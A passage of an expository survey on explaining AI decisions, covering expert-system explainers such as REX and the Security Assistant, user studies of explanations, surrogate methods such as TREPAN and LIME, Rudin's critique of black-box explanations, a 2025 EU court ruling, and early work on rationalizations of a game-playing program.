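The knowledge engineer can therefore ignore explanation until the expert system is working. The communication engineer doesn't need to understand how the solver works, although she must know the field well enough to explain it. Barzilay and colleagues fairly call the method "minimally intrusive", but its fifth step requires access to the rules, so the method wouldn't help someone who has bought a program whose rules they can't see.

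The method avoids the second search for an argument but keeps some of the duplication that its designers criticise in REX. The solver's knowledge and the communication model overlap, and people have to write both, as well as the mapping between them.

### How closely the text follows the reasoning

Suppose the team applied this method to the dam program. In the second step, the dam engineer writes that clogged drains are dangerous because drains normally let water out from under the dam. None of the solver's five rules contains that fact, but the knowledge engineer could attach it to D3, the rule that concludes high uplift from clogged drains. The fact would then enter the graph whenever D3 succeeds, but it would play no part in the verdict. The owner would get the missing physics without a second program having to find it.

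This makes the mapping a weak point when someone changes a rule. Suppose again that D5 mistakenly loses its third condition, that the reservoir level has not dropped. If the added rule copies only the conditions that D5 tested, the explanation will omit the reservoir, and a dam engineer might notice. But the knowledge engineer might have written a simpler rule that adds "the reservoir is steady" whenever D5 succeeds. When the operators next lower the reservoir, the explanation will include that statement even though it is false. A mapping written by hand can go out of date just like the prewritten text that Moore and Paris warned against.

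The Security Assistant also explains bad recommendations as readily as good ones, because its graph contains whatever the solver concluded. An independent explainer can fail to support a recommendation, but the Security Assistant can't, so the user has to judge the argument on its content.

Barzilay and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't readily extend to answering "why are you asking?" during a session, though the program can answer "why are you recommending this?" after it has finished. MYCIN answered the first question from its stack of unfinished goals. The communication model needn't contain such goals, because it isn't meant to mimic the reasoning. In the dam program, a half-filled graph could show that the flow from the drains has dropped, but not that the solver is asking about the reservoir because D5 depends on the answer. They thought the same kind of model might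 eventually answer such questions, and left this to future work.

The 1998 paper on the Security Assistant reports no evaluation of its explanations. It doesn't test whether software engineers understood the Ramstein text, record how long the added rules took to write, or compare the system with EES or REX on the same problem. The communication model came from a small set of explanations written for non-experts, so the claim that it matches how people think about security also needs testing. The finished program shows that the design can work in at least one case, but not that it takes less effort, which was the main argument for it.

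There is also little sign that the idea spread. A Stony Brook University page for the paper by Barzilay and colleagues lists 14 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications, although citations don't reliably show what software companies use.

### The four designs compared

In the table below, a cell that opens with a name gives that source's claim, and a cell marked "Inferred" gives a conclusion drawn from how the design works. Several of the sourced judgements come from people who had their own designs to promote. For example, the view that XPLAIN's explanations suit engineers best comes from Wick, who built REX. Moore and Paris would have disputed that view for EES, whose dialogue planner they built for end users.

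| | Trace (MYCIN) | Enriched knowledge base (XPLAIN, EES) | Reconstruction (REX) | Parallel representation (Security Assistant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extra knowledge** | *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*: English templates for the 60 building blocks of the rules | Barzilay and colleagues: explicit strategy and domain knowledge, from which the framework compiles the rules | Barzilay and colleagues: a separate body of domain knowledge, mainly about causes | Barzilay and colleagues: a communication model, rules to fill it in, and a text planner |
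| **Extra reasoning** | Inferred: none about the field; the program looks up recorded steps | Moore and Paris: planning how to present the reasons | Barzilay and colleagues: a second search, much like the solver's | Barzilay and colleagues: none about the field, only text planning |
| **Use with an existing system** | Inferred: yes, if the engine can keep a trace | Inferred: only by rebuilding the system in the framework | Barzilay and colleagues: yes, with the system unchanged | Barzilay and colleagues: yes, after adding some rules to it |
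| **Link to the actual reasoning** | Wick: the line of reasoning is the basis for everything in the explanation | Moore and Paris: the text comes from the same knowledge that solves the problem | Wick: plausible connections between observed parts of the reasoning | Barzilay and colleagues: the solver fills in the model as it reasons, but the model doesn't mimic the reasoning |
| **What breaks when rules change** | Inferred: little, unless a new rule needs a template that nobody has written | Inferred: little if developers regenerate the system; editing the rules by hand leaves the design record out of date | Inferred: the explainer may defend a verdict with reasons that the solver's authors have rejected | Inferred: the mapping may go out of date and put false statements in the text |
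| **Best-served reader** | Wick and Thompson: the engineer who maintains the system | Wick: the knowledge engineer, judging from XPLAIN | Wick: the end user who couldn't follow the solver's own strategy | Barzilay and colleagues: the user who wants a recommendation explained afterwards |

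## What experiments with users showed, 1981 to 1999

Wick and Thompson built REX on the assumption that a clear justification serves users better than a trace. Testing this requires people to read both kinds of explanation, and few researchers ran such tests. In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, Nunes and Jannach (2020) examined 217 studies of programs that give advice. Among the papers that proposed a new explanation technique or tool, none from the 1980s and about 13% from the 1990s evaluated it beyond a toy example.

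The studies also measured different things. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, list four kinds of effect: whether people use the explanations, what they learn, how they perceive the system, and what they decide. An explanation can have one of these effects without the others. An owner might accept the verdict of high uplift because the explanation sounds competent, without understanding it. Or he might understand how clogged drains raise the pressure and still act on a false alarm. To rely on the program correctly, he has to follow its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

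### What physicians asked for

MYCIN's developers cited a survey by Teach and Shortliffe (1981), reported in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, as evidence that physicians want explanations. Of the 146 physicians in the sample, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and 61 taught at Stanford's medical school or practised nearby. Those 61 were the 41% who replied out of 149 contacted.

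One part of the questionnaire listed 15 things that a consultation program should be able to do. The physicians marked each on a five-point scale, which Teach and Shortliffe scored from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). These are some of the averages:

| The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and flexible | 1.14 |
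| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |

The physicians rated explanation highest of the 15 items. They cared less about whether the program thought as they did, which is compatible with Wick's view that the reasoning and the explanation can differ. But they were rating features they might want, and read no explanations. Printing a program's rules and describing causes could both count as explaining a decision, so the survey results can't support one design over the other.

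Teach and Shortliffe concede that they can't generalise with certainty to physicians across the country, since most course participants had academic ties and the comparison group came from a similar population. The ranking does seem fairly stable, since the half of the participants who answered again after the course kept the same order, even though their demands had risen on average from 0.44 to 0.72.

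These physicians gave perfect accuracy low ratings. They would accept a program that sometimes made mistakes, so somebody would have to catch them. Teach and Shortliffe recommend that a program justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", but a persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis could make the mistake harder to catch.

### Auditors and three kinds of explanation

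*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) reports the experiment that bears most directly on REX's premise. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system for diagnostic auditing. The system offered three kinds of explanation: traces, justifications, and explanations of strategy like NEOMYCIN's.

Ye and Johnson studied how these explanations changed the auditors' beliefs about the system's conclusions. They found that explanations can make advice more acceptable, and that justification was the most effective kind for changing attitudes towards the system.

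The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument helps to show why a justification might convince people. Data support a claim, a warrant licenses the step from data to claim, and backing gives a reason to trust the warrant. At the dam, the claim is high uplift, the data are the findings, and the rules are the warrants. A trace contains all of these, but only a justification supplies the backing, which is the physics of seepage. The model also includes rebuttals, the circumstances in which a warrant fails. For example, a lowered reservoir is a rebuttal to "reduced flow means clogged drains". An explanation with plenty of backing and no rebuttal may convince readers without helping them notice an exception.

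The result supports Wick and Thompson's complaint about traces, but it doesn't favour REX over XPLAIN or EES, which also produce justifications. The experiment compared kinds of content using a simulated system, so it couldn't show which design would generate that content best. The sample was also small, and its twenty participants were specialists, more like the dam engineer than the owner. An owner would probably find it harder to tell a good justification from a bad one.

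The larger problem is that Ye and Johnson measured whether users accepted the system's conclusions. They expect their findings to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences, and are hard to verify. In those fields, a user persuaded by an explanation to believe something false may not find out for a long time, if ever.

Ratings can also rise for reasons unrelated to the advice. *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, a dissertation, reports that the presence of justifications influenced most of the users' perceptions of an expert system, including its ease of use, even though the justifications did not make the system any easier to use. If justifications can make the same controls seem easier to use, a higher rating for the advice is weak evidence that users have weighed the reasons given.

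### When users ask

The same dissertation compared explanations that appeared automatically with ones that users had to request, and concluded that having to press even a single key may affect whether users look at an explanation. By the end of the 1990s, the usual advice to designers was to make explanations specific to the case, and either to show them automatically where this wouldn't get in the way or to put them behind a link.

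Users tend to ask questions when something in the output looks odd. This is sensible, but it means they don't ask about mistakes that look normal. RIETO's "why not" and "info" commands have the same weakness.

Most of the evidence concerned explanations given after the advice. In *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, Arnold, Herbert and colleagues criticise earlier research for using simulated systems that generally offered only these explanations. MYCIN's WHY command gave explanations while the program was still collecting data, when a physician could correct a misunderstanding before it affected the diagnosis.

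An earlier experiment, by Berry and Broadbent (1987), tested explanations during a task. According to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), university students had to work out which factory was polluting a river, while a computer suggested which pollutants to test for. Some students received one block of explanation at the start, and others could ask "why" about the suggestions as they went. The second group did better at finding the factory. The explanations improved performance as well as opinions, although both forms gave information about the task and neither was a rebuilt argument.

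### Judges compare a program with biologists

Lester and Porter ran a much more careful test of generated text in *Developing and Empirically Evaluating Robust Explanation Generators* (1997). Their program, KNIGHT, answers questions such as "What happens during pollen tube growth?" from a knowledge base of more than 180,000 facts about plants. It selects a plan for explaining an object or a process, extracts the facts the plan requires, and turns them into English.

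Lester and Porter had agreed not to ask the biologists who built the knowledge base to rearrange it to suit KNIGHT. They could request changes only where facts were missing or inconsistent. This makes KNIGHT a fair test of whether a program can explain knowledge that people stored for general use.

The test went as follows:

1. KNIGHT wrote explanations of 388 concepts. Lester and Porter kept the 87 that had at least three sentences, then randomly chose 30 about objects and 30 about processes.
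2. Four biologists explained the same 60 concepts, 15 each, for first-year students.
3. Eight other biologists graded the 120 explanations from A to F, 15 each. They didn't know that a computer had written any of them, and no judge saw two explanations of the same concept.

With an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0, the average grades were:

| | KNIGHT | Biologists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality and coherence | 2.37 | 2.85 | 0.48 |
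| Content | 2.65 | 2.95 | 0.30 |
| Organisation | 2.45 | 3.07 | 0.62 |
| Writing style | 2.40 | 2.93 | 0.53 |
| Correctness | 3.07 | 3.16 | 0.09 |

Lester and Porter report that the gaps in content, organisation and correctness were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain them. The *p*-value for organisation, printed as 0.07, is probably a misprint. Organisation has the largest test statistic of the five, 2.73, while writing style has a smaller statistic, 2.54, and a *p*-value of 0.01. With 60 explanations on each side, 2.73 should give a *p*-value of about 0.007, which would make organisation KNIGHT's clearest weakness.

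The biologists' scores also varied a lot. The best biologist averaged 3.60, while KNIGHT averaged 1.93 on the same concepts. On the concepts the weakest biologist explained, KNIGHT scored higher, 2.07 to 1.60, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why a stored fact is easier to explain than a verdict

KNIGHT's texts describe structures and processes rather than justify a conclusion. Lester and Porter call them expository and contrast them with the causal explanations that reasoning programs produce. If someone asks what drains under a dam are for, a program can look up the answer and organize it. Every sentence must be true and the whole text must be clear, and an expert can grade both by reading it.

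If the owner asks why the program concluded that uplift is high at his dam, the answer has to connect general truths to the findings there, and it should address other causes that could have produced the same findings. If the answer is presented as an account of how the program reached its conclusion, it also has to match the program's reasoning. A judge who sees only the text can't check that match. She could give a paragraph on clogged drains an A for correctness even if the program had raised a false alarm.

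KNIGHT's results support part of the case for reconstruction, because they suggest that a program can produce the textbook material in a rebuilt argument at close to an expert's level of correctness. But REX also needs to put causes in a sensible order, and KNIGHT did worst on organisation. An argument about seepage is mostly about a process, and KNIGHT did worse on processes (2.10, against 2.77 for the biologists) than on objects (2.65, against 2.93).

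The judges, moreover, were biologists estimating how good a text was for beginners. No first-year student took a test on it. Lester and Porter mention that Mittal (1993) quizzed readers on a concept after they had read generated descriptions of it, which measures understanding more directly.

### Why acceptance can mislead

Nunes and Jannach distinguish effectiveness, which is helping users assess whether a recommendation suits them, from persuasiveness, which is nudging them towards it. They note that the two can conflict. For example, suppose a program gives 100 verdicts, 80 right and 20 wrong, and three groups of users read different explanations of them.

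| Explanation | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Persuasive justification | 76 | 19 | 95 | 77 |
| Justification that also covers rival causes | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 |

A researcher who measured only acceptance would choose the persuasive justification. It leads to more correct decisions than the trace, but only because the program is usually right. A user who accepted every verdict without reading anything would make 80 correct decisions. If accepting a wrong verdict does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, users shown the trace do 70 units of harm (10 × 5 + 20), users shown the persuasive justification do 99, and the third group does 24. A more persuasive justification is an improvement only if users also reject the wrong advice. Southwick had proposed this test, that an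 explanation should let the user act on a conclusion or refute it.

Few of the experiments came close to testing whether users relied on advice correctly. Ye and Johnson studied changes in belief. In a 1997 experiment that *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* summarises, Lerch and colleagues gave 67 students advice with no explanation, a prose explanation, or an explanation in the form of rules. They recorded how far the students agreed with the advice and how confident they were in it, but not whether the students were right. Berry and Broadbent measured success, but success shows correct reliance only when some of the computer's suggestions are bad.

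The closest study was Murphy (1990), also reported in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, in which 64 accounting students judged whether loans complied with accounting standards. One group used an expert system with explanations, another used it without them, and the third used a short printed guide. Afterwards, the students had to agree or disagree with a loan decision that could be wrong, and they took a written test of the standards. The group with the printed guide beat both of the others on the written test, but the expert-system groups did better on a new problem about a lease. Murphy was testing what the students had learned, however, and didn't compare traces with justifications.

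Users can also be too suspicious. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* describes later experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in which students used a simulated aid to search photographs for a camouflaged soldier. After seeing the aid make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had read why it might err, for instance because the shading of a tree can resemble a person. This kind of explanation raises reliance by telling users about a weakness, which they can then watch for.

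People seem to use similar material when they justify things to one another. Goguen and colleagues (1983), cited in the same review, analysed the Watergate transcripts and interviews about career choices and income tax. They found three types of justification: giving a reason, giving examples, and eliminating alternatives. The rebuilt dam argument includes reasons but omits the reservoir check that the solver used to eliminate an alternative.

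### The comparison nobody made

None of these experiments compared a REX-style argument with one generated from the knowledge base for the same conclusion. The auditors' preference for justification is a reason to give users more than a trace, but it doesn't show whether a second problem solver is better than a design like EES.

The dam program could provide a suitable test. Some of its verdicts would come from the correct rules and others from a version in which D5 has lost its third condition. Owners and dam engineers would each read a trace, a justification derived from the same knowledge as the rules, or a rebuilt argument, then decide whether to lower the reservoir. Researchers would count the real hazards each group acted on and the false alarms it rejected. Engineers would probably catch more false alarms from the trace. The decisions of owners, the people for whom Wick and Thompson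 designed REX, are harder to predict.

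## Separate explainers for learned models, 1996 to 2026

Suppose the dam's owner replaces rules D1 to D5 with a neural network, a program that gets its numerical settings by training on examples, in this case records from thousands of dams. After training, it predicts high uplift reliably, but it contains no readable rule like D5. A trace of its work would be a long list of multiplications and additions, and a design record couldn't explain the settings because no engineer chose them. Researchers call a model like this a black box.

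A second program can still explain the network, because it only has to send in readings and collect the answers. It usually builds a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate the network's outputs. The owner might then read a short decision tree instead of the network's settings.

### Imitation instead of domain knowledge

Histories of explainable AI discuss surrogates together with REX. In both designs, one program produces the answer and another explains it. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) describes REX as a component independent of the expert system it explained, then turns to surrogates for machine learning. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) moves from REX to surrogates in a single paragraph.

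REX, however, had its own knowledge of the field, whereas an ordinary surrogate learns only from the black box's answers. In sorting earlier reviews, Vilone and Longo (2020) similarly distinguish, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, between data-driven approaches, which extract knowledge from trained models without using what experts already know, and knowledge-driven approaches, which try to capture an expert's knowledge and logic. A comparison table by Chari and colleagues lists a knowledge store for MYCIN and the Explainable Expert Systems framework, but none for the surrogate method LIME.

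A surrogate describes only the black box, so a step that misdescribes the black box is wrong, whereas a step that REX adds can still be true of the dam. But imitation can expose the network's errors. If the network has learned that weak drain flow always means clogged drains, a good surrogate will reproduce that error where an engineer can see it, while a textbook argument about seepage would hide it.

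### TREPAN turns a network into a tree

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, present an algorithm called TREPAN that imitates a whole network with a decision tree. A decision tree sorts cases by asking a series of questions, and each path ends at a "leaf" that gives an answer. TREPAN builds the tree like this:

1. It has the network label the training examples. These labels are the network's own answers, whether or not they are correct.
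2. It starts with a single leaf that contains all the examples.
3. It finds the leaf *n* where another question could do most to improve agreement with the network. The score is *f*(*n*) = reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*)). Here reach(*n*) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity(*n*) is the estimated share of those on which tree and network agree.
4. If the leaf has too few examples, it invents more. It draws a random value for each feature from the range seen in training, respects the answers already given on the way to that leaf, and has the network label the result.
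5. It picks the question that best separates the network's answers, then tries to extend it into an "m-of-n" question. At the dam, this might ask whether at least two of three things hold: weak drain flow, water at the toe, and a steady reservoir.
6. It closes a new leaf once it is confident that nearly all the cases there get the same answer from the network. Otherwise it returns to step 3, until the tree reaches a size limit.

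Ordinary tree-building runs short of data near the bottom of the tree, and the invented examples make up the shortfall. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question and allowed 15 questions per tree. They defined accuracy as the percentage of test cases that a model classifies correctly, and fidelity as the percentage on which the tree and the network give the same classification.

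| Task | Network accuracy | Accuracy of a tree learned from the data (C4.5) | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees predicted better than trees learned directly from the data, although for promoters the difference could be due to chance. They were also compact. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees had 10 questions on average, compared with 155 for C4.5's. Craven and Shavlik used such counts as a stand-in for comprehensibility, which they considered hard to measure.

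On the promoter task, the tree's accuracy was higher than its fidelity, meaning that it was right more often than it agreed with the network. Each DNA sequence either is a promoter or isn't, so whenever the two models disagree, exactly one of them is right. It follows from the figures that the tree was right and the network wrong in nearly 6% of all cases. These cases count in the tree's favor as a predictor but against it as an explanation, because it gives reasons for an answer that the network didn't give.

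### LIME explains one prediction at a time

A tree with 15 questions can't do justice to a model that classifies photographs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, therefore imitate the black box only in the neighbourhood of a single case. Their method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It looks for the explanation

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* ∈ *G* of [*L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*)].

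In words, LIME chooses the simple model that best balances closeness to the black box against its own complexity.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | The case to explain, in the form the black box accepts |
| *f* | The black box; *f*(*x*) is the probability it gives to the class in question |
| *G*, *g* | The family of simple models allowed, and one member of it |
| πₓ(*z*) | How close an altered case *z* is to *x* |
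| *L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) | How badly *g* imitates *f* near *x* |
| Ω(*g*) | How complex *g* is |
| ξ(*x*) | The simple model that LIME returns as the explanation |

Ribeiro and colleagues mostly use linear models, which give each part of the case a weight and add the weights up. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Divide the case into parts that people recognise, such as words or patches of an image. A list of ones and zeros, *x*′, records which parts are present.
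2. Make *N* altered copies by removing parts at random. For each copy, *z*′ lists the parts that remain, and *z* is the copy in the form the black box accepts.
3. Run the black box on every copy to get *f*(*z*).
4. Give each copy the weight πₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²), where *D* measures distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls as copies get less like the original.
5. Choose at most *K* parts, then find the weights *w* in *g*(*z*′) = *w* · *z*′ that minimise the sum of πₓ(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² over all the copies. This sum is *L*. The limit on parts is Ω, which is infinite for any longer explanation.

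In an invented example, a model reads inspectors' notes and estimates the probability that a dam needs urgent work. One note contains the word "seepage" and the heading "Form 7". The model gives 0.9 for the full note, 0.5 without "Form 7", 0.4 without "seepage", and 0 without either. Weights of 0.5 for "seepage" and 0.4 for "Form 7" fit all four results exactly. If inspectors fill in Form 7 only after somebody has found a problem, the model is partly copying a decision people have already made. An engineer could spot this from the weights.

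Ribeiro and colleagues found a real case of this kind in a model that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. It was 94% accurate on test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

They also ran a test with 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The students saw ten predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a clue it might be using. After seeing which parts of each image mattered to the model, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students saw only a bad model, so explanations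 that made them suspicious of any model would also have lowered trust. But general suspicion wouldn't explain why so many more students mentioned snow.

LIME's explanations depend on the chosen parts and on the randomly altered copies of the case. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that patches can't explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour covers the whole image. A straight-line approximation also fails if the black box behaves irregularly even close to the case. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the random sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanations. One way to measure that uncertainty is to resample the data and check how stable the surrogate's weights are, which *φ-Table* (2025) reports together with the surrogate's fidelity.

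### What a fidelity score can hide

Suppose a surrogate tree agrees with the dam network on 950 of 1,000 dams. Operators have recently lowered the reservoir at 100 of the 1,000 dams, and 40 of the 50 disagreements are in that group.

| Dams | Number | Agreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir recently lowered | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All others | 900 | 890 | 98.9% |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

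This could happen if the network has learned that a lower reservoir reduces drain flow and the tree has not. An owner who has just lowered his reservoir would read an explanation advertised as 95% faithful, but for dams like his, the tree matches the network only slightly more than half the time.

TREPAN's score would identify the problem if the tree had a leaf for each group. The lowered reservoirs would score 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and the rest about 0.01, so TREPAN would add its next question at the lowered reservoirs' leaf. A reader who sees only the overall fidelity would not see the problem. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes fidelity calculated separately for each class and fidelity in the neighbourhood of one case. Separate figures for "high uplift" and "normal uplift" might still miss the problem because the group depends on the reservoir, so someone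 has to think of checking the lowered reservoirs separately.

A surrogate can agree with the black box on every case and still give the wrong reason. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove this in *How do I fool you?* with two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that always have the same value in the data. The black box outputs 1 when *x*₂ ≥ 0, and the surrogate outputs 1 when *x*₁ ≥ 0. Fidelity is 100%, yet the surrogate uses a feature that the black box ignores. At the dam, these features could be readings from two pressure gauges placed side by side. While both gauges work, the mistake makes no difference. If the gauge for *x*₂ sticks, the network will make errors and the explanation will send the engineer to the other gauge.

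Artificial test cases can sometimes expose this. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so it would produce cases in which the two gauges disagree. If positive and negative readings were equally likely, the two rules would then agree only half the time. But many of these cases could never occur at a real dam, and a surrogate that fits them may be less accurate on the ones that do.

### Law students and the bail model

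Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether surrogates of this kind would mislead people. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, with 37 features for each. They asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to using race and gender, and they most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

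The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring both of the features the students wanted. It was 83% accurate. They also built three surrogates for it with nearly equal fidelity. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one surrogate, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

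| What the students saw | Shows race and gender | Shows jail and court record | Fidelity | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The students were all judging the same model. Their trust depended on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation, and their written reasons confirm this. The researchers had told them beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but this didn't protect them from being misled.

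Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too wide to be explained by the small groups. The experiment shows that a developer with something to hide could truthfully publish a high fidelity score for a misleading surrogate. It doesn't show how often an honest developer would produce one by accident, because the researchers designed the surrogates to mislead. Six other students could explore several explanations of the model, such as by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model.

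### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin concludes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019) that, for decisions that seriously affect people's lives, developers should build models that people can read, such as short lists of rules, so that the model itself is the explanation.

Cynthia Rudin's central argument is that explanations of a black box "must be wrong". If a surrogate computed exactly what the original model does, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, she argues, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and users can't know whether to trust any of them.

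This goes a little too far. The developer has both outputs for every case, so the program can withhold an explanation whenever the surrogate and the black box disagree. For the 100 dams with lowered reservoirs, it would withhold 40. The harder problem is the one with the two gauges, where the outputs agree but the surrogate gives the wrong reason. Rudin gives a real example. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether people will be arrested again after release. Their model depended on race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, except through its correlations with age and criminal history. A surrogate can therefore make a model appear to use race when it doesn't, as well as hide its use of race.

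Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate. She finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on data with meaningful features. A model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions without proving that no readable model has similar accuracy.

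One objection is that complex models sometimes predict better. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the best black box had an AUC of 0.917, and a readable additive model had 0.900. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The study also built predictors from explanations of the black box, and these lost only a little of its performance on the datasets tested. It concludes that explaining an accurate black box keeps the accuracy and loses little of what the readable model would have shown.

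This result doesn't refute Rudin, who claims only that a trade-off isn't inevitable. Whether 0.900 is "similar" to 0.917 depends on the decision. The test also doesn't measure whether a person could understand the explanations. The study illustrates another of her complaints, that developers now have two models to debug. At one stage, a natural-looking reading of LIME's output inverted every explanation. The researchers caught the error and added an automatic check for it.

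Another objection is that the person who needs an explanation often can't choose the model. A hospital may have bought a risk calculator whose workings the seller keeps secret. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model and a human analyst each built surrogates for clinical models. The language model's surrogates were off by an average of 0.126 in log-odds, and the analyst's by 0.186. For a patient with a 10% risk, an error of 0.126 would give about 9% or 11%. That is close enough for many purposes, but because 0.126 is an average, the error could be much larger for some group of patients.

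### Matching outputs, matching reasons

Other recent work supports Rudin's distinction between imitating a model's answers and describing how it reached them. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines the use of open language models, whose internals researchers can inspect, to explain closed ones. It finds that neither matching predictions nor similar internal mechanisms guarantee that two models give the same importance to the same parts of the input. It recommends testing a surrogate for the kind of claim it will be used to support. An auditor who wants to know which features matter therefore needs to compare the surrogate's important features with the model's. Ribeiro and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they tried LIME on models whose important features they already knew, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features.

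*Faithful to What?* (2025) reports that linear surrogates closely matched a network's outputs but predicted worse than the network, and sometimes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The surrogates had missed whatever gave the network its advantage. Craven and Shavlik's trees had predicted better than trees learned from the data, so whether imitation produces a good predictor seems to depend on the models and the task.

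Some researchers are putting domain knowledge back into explainers. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool that reasons logically over a decision tree, which may be a surrogate for a black box, and lets users add background knowledge. At the dam, an engineer could state that the reservoir can't go below a certain level and ask for the smallest change that would reverse the verdict. This is closer to REX than LIME is, but the tool assumes that the surrogate has high fidelity. If the tree is wrong about how the network treats lowered reservoirs, the tool can give the engineer a false answer about the network even when its logic is valid.

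### The procedure actually applied

European law now limits how far some explanations may depart from the model. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data to produce the result.

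A REX-style argument would not satisfy this by itself. It might correctly explain, from textbook knowledge of lending, why someone in the customer's position is a poor risk, but the customer is entitled to know how the assessment used the data. The Court didn't rule on surrogates, but by the same reasoning a surrogate would be acceptable only as far as it described the real procedure. The bail surrogate that left out race and gender would therefore fail, despite its fidelity of 98.2%.

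The Court also said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step, such as a full trace, would be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. In an example of such a counterfactual explanation from Confalonieri and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells her that it would have lent to her at £45,000. The bank can check this by running its actual model with the higher income, so the statement doesn't depend on a surrogate. It doesn't tell her whether income is a good reason to refuse the loan, which a justification would have to address.

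## Language models that write the explanation, 2018 to 2026

A surrogate produces a tree or a list of weights, and someone still has to turn that into an argument the dam's owner can follow. XPLAIN and the Security Assistant did this with hand-coded text routines. A language model can write fluent explanations without such routines, but it can do so even with no information about how the other system reached its answer.

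### A player's reasons for a program's moves

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017; published version 2018), in *Rationalization*, propose explaining a program's behaviour as if a person had behaved that way. They point out, much as Wick did, that people don't always have access to their own reasons and often make up a plausible account when asked. They accept that a rationalization may misdescribe how the program decided, provided it gives some insight into what the program is doing.

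They tried this on a program that plays *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a road full of cars and then a river on floating logs:

1. Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, then matched their remarks to their moves. This produced 225 pairs of a move and a remark.
2. From these pairs the researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar remarks for any situation in the game.
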